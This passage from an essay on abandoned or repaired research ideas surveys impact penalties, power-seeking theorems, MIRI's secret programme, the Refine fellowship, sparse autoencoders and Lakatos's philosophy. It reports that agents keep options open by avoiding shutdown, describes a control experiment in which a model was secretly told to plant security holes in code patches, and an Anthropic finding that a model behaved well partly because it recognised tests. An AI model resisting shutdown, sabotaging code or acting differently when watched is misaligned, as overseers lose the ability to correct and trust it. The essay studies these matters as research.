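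Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour, which supports the idea that the same kinds of damage hinder most goals. But Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself.

The penalty's weight, λ, had to be set carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. That made the fraction in the formula 1, and finishing the task was worth 1 − λ. If λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Turner had shown in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without also changing its ability to pursue some other goal.

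### SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly means comparing every state with every other, which is feasible for a gridworld with a few dozen states. A more realistic environment might have a billion states, and so 10^18 pairs. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. They judged in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments like theirs.

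Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried it the following year. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It could also destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its reward. Learning a random reward for each of billions of states would have taken far too long, so the researchers let the agent wander for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. Raising this number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could raise the number, and 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty.

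These are the results compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also tried a crude penalty on every changed cell. It protected the green patterns well in the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, often better than the attainable utility penalty did, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

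Surprisingly, a single, almost meaningless auxiliary goal worked at all in such a large world. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they were trained on, and the results varied a lot between sets of levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what the researchers had found in gridworlds, and they could only guess why. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

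### Reasons for pessimism

Better training might fix some of this, but the penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description of the four-square room leaves out the vase, there are only four states and breaking the vase incurs no penalty. If the description includes the vase and which of ten directions it faces while unbroken, and the agent can turn it, there are 34 states. Breaking the vase then makes 30 of them unreachable, and the penalty rises from 0.43 to 0.88.

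Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that depends on what people care about. In Stuart Armstrong's example, an agent might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the bucket might hold special water. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. People could supply their values through how states are described or by giving some states more weight. But the point of an impact measure was to avoid specifying those values, and she wasn't certain that supplying them this way would be easier than learning them in general.

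In 2019, after a funder had publicly doubted that impact measures would help much with alignment, Turner asked on LessWrong why people were pessimistic and listed his own reasons first. A penalty takes time and computing power, so competitors would be tempted to leave it out. It would matter most if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, and in that situation a single developer who set the penalty's weight too low could cause a disaster. It was also unclear how low-impact agents would get the world out of that situation.

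Christiano had raised a different concern. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world change faster and people understood less and less of it. No single action would need a large impact, and a penalty can't prevent this if the benefit of each step outweighs the small penalty for it. He also wanted AI to help negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build better-aligned AI, all of which should have a large impact. He could see a use for impact measures if everybody had agreed not to transform the world with AI but worried about doing so by accident, though he thought that situation unlikely.

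### From impact to power

An agent that could do well at many different goals is powerful in the ordinary sense. Turner had noticed this connection in his first post on the measure, and in 2021 he and colleagues defined power as average attainable utility. They proved that in many simple decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. For example, suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down or enter a room with three states, and each of the four outcomes has a random reward. The best outcome is in the room three times out of four. Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, which includes the work on penalties, is titled *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

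*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that these theorems are poor evidence that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorems also count possible rewards without accounting for which ones a sensible designer would choose. This is a good objection to using the theorems as a forecast, though the mathematics is still correct.

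Turner has come to share some of these doubts. The theorems treat reward as the agent's goal, but a system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward. He has sometimes imagined retracting the 2021 paper to stop it from misleading people.

### What the researchers concluded

Krakovna wrote in 2022 that impact measures were not very useful for alignment "apart from deconfusion" (clearing up muddled ideas), and that she too had moved on. She thought more highly of the work on power-seeking, which she often used to explain the risks to other machine learning researchers. Turner replied that he couldn't really imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment would have gone unsolved without it.

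In a retrospective on his doctorate that year, he called attainable utility preservation "pointless" for aligning AI as capable as humans, although he was still proud that one random goal could produce cautious behaviour. He thought he should have stopped much earlier. He had kept to clearly bounded problems because proving new theorems felt good, and had put off working out how those problems fitted into alignment.

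By 2024 he had another reason. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and agents trained from scratch with rewards, but language models learn human concepts from text. A robot controlled by one might break a vase by accident, but it is unlikely to treat a request to clean the room as an order to clean it at any cost. He could still imagine using the penalty to make language-model agents check with people before doing anything drastic, though he added that simply asking them to check might be enough.

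### Two later uses

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reuses the penalty as one of five parts of an agent's objective. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The five parts, from most to least weight, reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. For the fourth part, the agent estimates several auxiliary quantities before and after an action, using its beliefs about the parts of the world it can't see, and is penalized for the average change. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for the person, tells the truth, and doesn't tamper with the off switch.

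The penalty has little to do with this result. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any impact at all earns the maximum penalty of 1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy the theorem. Waiting scores 1 on the first part and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 14 points after multiplying by the weight of 7. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 8, impact by 3 and the task by 2, or 13 in all. The agent therefore waits whatever the penalty is. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents.

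Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to what Turner imagined for language models. In their method, an AI proposes several actions and scores their usefulness, U. Several weaker overseers score the actions too, and one action, a₀, serves as a safe default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score. This is Turner's penalty with the overseers' scores in place of auxiliary goals. The weight is no longer fixed. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η sets the speed. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

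Overman and Bayati prove that the rate of harm can't stay above the target for long. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the system always picks the safe default once λ reaches 3. Then the number of harmful actions can never exceed the number the target allows by more than 11, no matter how long the system runs or what situations it encounters.

They tested this on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and the quickest patch was the safe default. Half the time, Sonnet had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

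| Rule | Patches with a security hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the quickest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets well, but choosing at random between two patches could have done almost as well. Using the most thorough patch one time in eleven, and otherwise the quickest, would let through 5% bad patches and solve about 13.5% of the problems, two or three fewer out of 300 than the method did. The overseers' scores added little here, and the control came mostly from adjusting the weight after each mistake. The proof requires the default to be harmless and every other action to have some positive penalty, but it doesn't require the scores to be good.

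The overseers did more in text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, while the reward fell from 435 to 332. Always choosing the safest action earned 250, and randomly mixing this strategy with the original one to get the same violation rate would earn roughly 300.

Adjusting the weight also helps when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared their method with Turner's fixed weight in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In 70 steps of summer, the agent with a fixed weight of 0.2 did more harm than theirs (88 compared with 61), and its longest wait was 24 steps, compared with 14. In winter, the fixed-weight agent did less harm (19 compared with 55) but visited only 19 squares, compared with 36. These are single runs with one fixed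 weight, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

It is doubtful whether this method is a successor in the strict sense. It uses Turner's formula, and the games suggest that the formula helps, but the guarantee would hold with many other penalties. The method also solves a different problem, controlling how often harm happens in the long run, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it less suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after somebody has noticed some harm, which is too late if the first mistake is irreversible. Krakovna and Turner had wanted impact measures largely to prevent such mistakes.

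## Alignment research programmes that were stopped

Krakovna and Turner each decided for themselves to stop working on impact measures. A larger programme ends when the people running it decide to use its staff and money for something else. That can be the right decision even if nobody has broken the idea, as when Ought stopped its experiments and built Elicit. The end of a programme is therefore weaker evidence against an idea than an attack like Shamir's. How much weaker depends on why the programme ended, and outsiders can judge that only if the researchers explain what they tried.

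### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a huge collection of numbers to reduce the network's errors. Nobody designs the resulting network, which is very hard to understand. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley known for mathematical work on AI agents, began looking for an alternative. According to MIRI's *2018 Update*, it wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. The researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language based on mathematical functions.

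MIRI's researchers wanted clearer concepts so that people could think about alignment coherently. They didn't expect this software to do practical tasks like sorting pictures of cats any time soon. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that nobody there expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it would lead to a way to tackle every basic alignment problem. It also seemed easier to expand than the older mathematical work, because good engineers could contribute.

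Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Part of the reason was that they thought the field had a deadline, so it was better to drop slow work and try something else. Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

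Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI kept supporting it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, having lost much of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

MIRI stopped this programme because progress was slow, and there is no public record of anyone breaking it. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders had no proposal to attack or repair, and we can't tell whether the idea was a dead end.

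### What the secrecy cost

From 2018, MIRI kept most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Axios called this the most extreme response it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI research (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

Soares explained the worry with two examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. This shows how large the rounding errors could be but doesn't make any calculation faster, so an alignment idea of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photo by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so an idea of that kind could be risky to publish. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind MIRI would find. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in meetings when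 they knew that nothing they said would be shared outside.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get feedback and raise money. Soares was less worried about depriving other researchers of useful ideas, because he thought half-finished ones would do them little good. He may have been right about the ideas, but he overlooked the value of knowing how they failed. The knapsack helped cryptographers because they could study and attack it. Someone who now has an idea like MIRI's can't find out how far MIRI got with it. Soares's three possible explanations also lead to different decisions. If the execution was bad, it might be worth trying again, but if the theory was wrong, somebody would have to change the theory first.

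MIRI was slow to publish even its successful results. While working on the new programme, Soares solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is roughly how an AI could justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way. He wrote in 2018 that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. By contrast, anyone can build on MIRI's public work from the same period, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

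The lack of information also makes it hard to judge whether the programme was a sensible risk. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in his personal view, a large research push that "didn't pan out" had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the 2017 programme or a later effort. Another commenter asked which failures had been justifiable at the time and how much MIRI had spent on each project. The employee said that MIRI doesn't publish complete lists because it wants to stay free to try unusual things without justifying each one at length, not because of secrecy.

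### Refine

Shimi had defended many doubtful alignment programmes in his essay on productive mistakes, and he also tried to produce new ones. In 2022 he ran Refine at Conjecture in London, a three-month fellowship for people who wanted to develop their own approaches to alignment. He argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers were put off by the belief that they first had to master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning, and that those who started anyway got almost no feedback. Refine paid its fellows and gave them colleagues and criticism of their ideas.

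Refine's goal was to create researchers with radically different agendas from the existing ones. By that standard, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the first group zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

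Five people are too few to show that the method doesn't work. If each had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, all five would fail about a third of the time. Shimi also counted the results only a few weeks after the programme ended. By Shimi's own theory, a productive mistake may look unpromising for a long time, and eighteen years passed between the knapsack and Ajtai's function.

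He blamed the programme's design more than the participants. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities that already discussed AI risk a great deal, so he had little chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He had also spent much of the time discussing his own theories and commenting on people's ideas. In hindsight, he would have started with a tour of existing research and asked participants to find as many flaws as possible in models of alignment, which is close to the breaker's job in Christiano's method.

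These faults sound fixable, but Shimi didn't plan a second group because doing it properly would have taken more effort. Another training programme, SERI MATS, was also doing well and seemed open to some of his ideas, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves them to work out what solving alignment requires, and he wanted to work on that question directly.

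Refine ended mainly because Shimi changed his strategy, and his diagnosis of what went wrong remains untested. But he published the diagnosis within weeks, and the participants had put about 25 posts on a public forum. Anyone who wants to run a similar programme can start with his list of mistakes. Refine was much smaller than MIRI's project but left a far more useful account of its failure.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

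A neural network's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, in which many concepts seem to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns from a much larger collection. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one concept people can recognise.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to find patterns in a model's activity that match its concepts. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the patterns with, so the team looked for a practical task where SAEs should help. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the chatbot's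 safety training. Others contained harmful text but were innocent, for example because the user only wanted its words counted.

The simplest competitor was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained it on about 4,000 labelled examples. They expected it to pick up accidental features of the training data, whereas a probe based on a few SAE patterns would have to rely on relevant concepts. They therefore expected the SAE probe to do better on about 3,850 new examples, which came from different sources and included different jailbreaks.

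Instead, the linear probe did better on new examples than the SAE probes. It scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new examples, where the score is the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe using a single SAE pattern couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about twenty patterns could, but it scored noticeably lower on the new examples. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

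Part of the trouble was that the SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the lists, the score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of examples, but by 0.048 on the new kinds.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and the researchers noticed this because one of the best SAE patterns responded to question marks. They corrected the data, which probably made the linear probe better too.

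It is hard to say what the experiment shows about SAEs in general, because the SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Afterwards, the researchers weren't sure that even a perfect SAE should have performed best.

Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had also found no consistent advantage for SAE probes, even in difficult conditions such as little data or many wrong labels. An earlier post about that project had been more hopeful, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the final results "substantially more negative". The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share two researchers. Other groups had disappointing results using SAEs to remove knowledge from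 models or steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

The team therefore gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority, while stressing that SAEs were not useless. Published tests had refuted the prediction that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar examples, but Smith and colleagues admitted that they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

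In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* identified "significant tactical errors" in the work. The team had mostly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild the lists with a given number of patterns, without knowing how accurate a useful SAE had to be. The team thought it would have learned faster from practical tasks.

In one example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model never misbehaved, partly because it was good at recognising tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal state linked to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this much simpler method.

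### Sparse autoencoders since then

Later tests cast more doubt on whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, only about 30% of the patterns match.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on lists of 100 numbers, each made by combining about twenty of 3,200 invented patterns. Some patterns were common and others very rare, as in real models. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of the patterns, nearly all common, although these three designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the lists. The fourth found 43%. When all patterns were equally common, the fourth found 99.9% and the others almost none, so the failure is partly due to particular designs.

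They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts random, and compared them with ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's internal state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well an AI can explain the patterns | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few patterns | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to what the model does | 0.72 | 0.73 |

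A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on the tests without having learned much. This is a serious problem for the tests but less damaging to SAEs themselves. In one version, each pattern could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

Researchers are still designing new SAEs, and the negative results help them judge their progress. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that clearly beat older ones on a standard set of tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Some studies still report that SAEs do better than simple probes. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that positive results with Google's Gemma models came from comparisons with probes that read the model's state only at the end of the text. In Kantamneni and colleagues'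 study, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared when the probes could use the whole text. According to the survey, this may not explain every disagreement.

SAEs have worked better for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. They have helped to uncover a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, and to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. DeepMind's team itself trained a large new set for every Gemma 3 model with up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives a surge of work using SAEs as the reason, although Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental SAE research still has a lower priority. Anthropic used SAE patterns when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

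Anthropic has also developed a method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that does not use a fixed collection of patterns. It trains one network to turn a model's internal state into a written description, and another to recover the state from the description alone. The score is higher when the recovered state is closer to the original. Like SAEs, the method rebuilds a model's state from something people can interpret. But autoencoders are much older than their use in interpretability, so it is doubtful whether the method counts as a successor to SAEs in the strict sense.

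## Features that separate repairable ideas from dead ends

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the flaws in sparse autoencoders were fundamental or fixable. One of Shimi's commenters had asked more generally whether ideas that later proved valuable had recognisable qualities while they still looked like garbage. The table compares the earlier failures to help identify such qualities. It omits MIRI's private programme because outsiders don't know what failed.

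| Proposal | What broke | What people kept | Time from break to repair or successor | Cost in generality | Does the result still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack encryption (1978) | The disguise left traces of the easy list | Lattice reduction; adding up a secret selection | 15 years | None | Yes, though trust in structured lattices fell in 2026 |
| Black-box obfuscation | Some programs give away their secrets to anyone who has working code | A weaker goal | None (same paper) | Only makes equivalent programs look alike | Yes |
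| The 2013 obfuscator | Testing for zero leaked secrets | Theorems that let weaker tools do the job | 4 years | None, but far too slow to use | Yes, except against quantum computers |
| Needham-Schroeder protocol (1978) | A dishonest user could pose as someone else | Everything, plus one name | None (same paper) | None | Yes |
| BAN logic (1989) | The translation assumed honest users | Rules about freshness and who said what | 4 years | None, but proofs became too long to write by hand | Modern tools don't use it |
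| Debate (2018) | Obfuscated arguments | Two debaters who follow one line of argument | 3 to 5 years | Every step written out, or stable arguments only | Yes, but the latest protocol is two months old |
| Amplification (2018) | Some questions don't split | The assistants, in imitative generalization | No lasting repair | Unknown | No |
| Impact penalties (2018) | The penalty depends on how the designer describes the world | The formula | About 7 years | Somebody has to notice each harm | Yes, for a different problem |
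| Sparse autoencoder probes | Simpler probes did better on new kinds of examples | Use for exploring models | No repair | Unknown | No |

Six features might explain why some of these ideas did better than others:

- The fault lies in a part that people can replace.
- The goal is exact enough to outlive the construction.
- The break names an obstacle that other proposals face too.
- The attack is itself a new tool.
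- Each repair reduces what people have to assume, instead of hiding the same weakness.
- People can find failures cheaply.

These features come from the cases in the table, so a good fit with those cases doesn't yet show that they predict anything.

### Replaceable parts and exact goals

The Needham-Schroeder protocol is the best example of a fault in a replaceable part, since Lowe fixed it by only adding one name to one message. BAN logic is the weakest example, because researchers moved on to other tools even after Syverson and van Oorschot replaced its faulty translation step.

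It can take years to find the faulty part of a method, and a method that can't be repaired may still solve part of a problem. The essay *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how people typically solve a major problem. They try a method on simple cases and realise that it works only where some property P holds. Then they find cases without P, trace the method's failures to the absence of P, and give up trying to adapt the method. Somebody borrows a second method from another field for the remaining cases, and eventually the two methods together cover every case.

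Indistinguishability obfuscation is the best example of an exact goal. Its 2001 definition still held each time attackers broke a multilinear map used to build it. The strongest counterexample to the claim that an exact goal makes an idea repairable is virtual black-box obfuscation, whose goal was just as exact but which no method can achieve for all programs.

Exactness did help people discover that impossibility. *How to do theoretical research* makes the same point about sorting algorithms. Suppose the goal is to sort n numbers with fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons, which is about 19,900 for a list of 1,000. A method that compares every pair needs 499,500, so a single list shows it fails. If the goal is only to be "fast enough", no list can settle the question. The essay also advises researchers to keep working on an algorithm that seems "intuitively broken" until they can state exactly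 why it fails.

### Obstacles and attacks that outlive a proposal

In these cases, identifying obfuscated arguments as an obstacle led to the most progress. Once Barnes and Christiano had described them, other researchers knew what a repair had to overcome, and three later protocols addressed the problem directly.

The counterexample to the proposals in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the human simulator, a reporter that says what a person would believe. *How to do theoretical research* illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Two cameras watch a diamond, and each shows a diamond if it is there or if somebody has hacked the cameras. In logic, both readings are "d or h". The two letters play the same role, so nobody can tell from the formula which one stands for the diamond. A solution has to use something that isn't in the formula. The proposals were quick attempts that might have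 worked, and their failure made the difficulty much clearer, but five years later nobody has overcome it. People can learn from a well-described obstacle what a repair has to do, but not whether one exists.

A powerful new attack is a sign that other people will benefit from the work, but it is little help in judging whether the broken proposal can be saved. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), observed that mathematicians often turn counterexamples into new examples, which open up new fields. Lattice reduction similarly became a standard tool after the knapsack attacks. But nobody saved the disguised list, which makes the knapsack the most damaging case for this feature. By contrast, Lowe's attack needed no new mathematics, and the protocol it broke was the easiest to repair.

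### How to answer a counterexample

Obfuscation is the best example of repairs that reduced what people had to assume. They cut the number of hidden values that a map had to multiply together from more than 30 to two. The extra layers added to the knapsack cryptosystem, by contrast, only repeated the same disguise. Debate is the hardest case to classify because its repairs dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power but added the condition that arguments must be stable. It isn't obvious whether that condition solves the problem or just excludes the cases where it occurs.

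Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, offers a way to tell the difference. He wrote it as a dialogue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A teacher claims that this total is 2 for every polyhedron, and offers a proof:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
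3. Remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that doesn't change the total, until only one is left. Its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and the face that was cut out makes 2.

A student then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Its total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The class comes up with four ways to respond:

- Gamma wants to scrap the claim and start again. Lakatos calls this surrender. The teacher objects that Columbus didn't reach India but still found something interesting.
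- Delta says that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron at all, and changes the definition to exclude it. He does the same with later counterexamples. Lakatos calls this monster-barring.
- Beta accepts the exceptions and lists them: no hollows, no tunnels, and so on. When the list keeps growing, he retreats to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is exception-barring.
- The teacher looks for the step of the proof that fails. A hollow cube can't be stretched flat after losing a face, so he restricts the claim to solids that can. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, because a lemma is a step in a proof.

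The teacher's method also helps with the next counterexample, a small cube standing on a larger one, with a total of 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It has no hollow or tunnel, so Beta's list of exceptions doesn't cover it. The fault is in the second step of the proof, because the face around the small cube is a ring, and a single diagonal doesn't cut a ring in two. The teacher therefore requires that any diagonal divide its face. Beta expected him to demand triangular faces, which would exclude even an ordinary cube. Lakatos has the teacher explain that people who only restrict the conjecture to safe cases don't have to study the proof this closely.

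The complete dialogue, *Proofs and Refutations* (1964), adds that monster-barring hides what has changed. Delta keeps his original sentence, including "all polyhedra", but "polyhedra" now means something else.

The argument for the knapsack falsely assumed that disguised lists are as hard as any others. Extra layers and marker digits each made an existing attack harder but did not correct this assumption, so both fixes resemble Beta's list of exceptions. Ajtai proved a true version of the assumption, for random lists, but that meant giving up the hidden easy list.

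Debate's stability condition is much closer to lemma-incorporation. The 2018 theorem assumed that an honest debater can always find the lie. Brown-Cohen and Irving worked out when a dishonest debater can hide his errors, and made stability a condition of their theorem to exclude those cases. Because the condition was part of the theorem, others could find and correct the mistake in its first definition. The 2023 protocol, in which every step is written out, is more like Beta's retreat to convex solids.

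Barnes's complaint that the 2025 title was misleading resembles Lakatos's complaint about Delta, since a familiar promise now covered fewer arguments. But Brown-Cohen and Irving stated the restriction openly. It also isn't circular, because people can work out whether an argument is stable without running a debate.

Even a good condition can exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. Its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, which fits the original claim, but it can't be stretched flat, so the teacher's theorem doesn't cover it. This suggests looking for a rule that covers all polyhedra. Debate's stability condition similarly excludes some true answers.

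### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos later turned from single proofs to long series of theories, which he called research programmes. Their supporters protect a hard core of central ideas by changing the assumptions around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the programme was progressive. In a progressive programme, each new version predicts something unexpected, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Newton's theory let Halley predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or if their new predictions are false.

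Lakatos also had a test for work that doesn't make predictions about the world. He had no objection to a change of problem if the new one was more interesting than the old. He thought the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap solved problems, but he had created many of them himself along the way.

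The knapsack patches fail the first test. Their hard core was the disguised easy list, and each new version came with a prediction that it would resist attack. Merkle bet money on one of these predictions and lost. Obfuscation shows why the second test is useful. People who designed new multilinear maps were mostly solving problems that earlier maps had created. Only the researchers who steadily reduced what the maps had to do were getting closer to the original goal.

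Debate has made theoretical progress, since each new protocol removed a limitation of the one before. But Lakatos also required a research program's predictions to come true, and experiments with trained debaters have had mixed results.

### Feyerabend's objection

In a chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test has practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. Without a limit, he wrote, Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament". But whatever the limit, one can still ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

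Two historical cases give some support to his view. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers couldn't detect this until 1838, almost three centuries after he published it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* also describes a case where the test itself failed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that attempts to explain group differences in IQ by environment were degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores between generations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

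A time limit would also have worked badly in cryptography. Ten years after the 2001 definition, nobody had a candidate for general obfuscation, so a funder who stopped then would have missed the first one by two years. The same limit, counted from Shamir's attack, would have let knapsack designers keep patching until 1992, long after the main attacks.

Lakatos replied that his rules were for judging how well a programme is doing, not for advising people what to work on. People may keep working on a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record. Feyerabend thought this was hardly different from "anything goes". He compared it to a state whose police may call people criminals but never arrest anyone. According to Motterlini (2013), the two men planned a book in which Lakatos would answer Feyerabend at length, but Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing his part. The *Stanford Encyclopedia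 of Philosophy* reports that Lakatos's surviving letters contain many threats to demolish Feyerabend but no counterargument.

Feyerabend is right that researchers can't use the test to decide when to abandon a programme. Lakatos's demand for honesty is still useful, because someone choosing between two programmes can compare their records even if neither record is conclusive.

### Cheap failures, and why alignment has fewer of them

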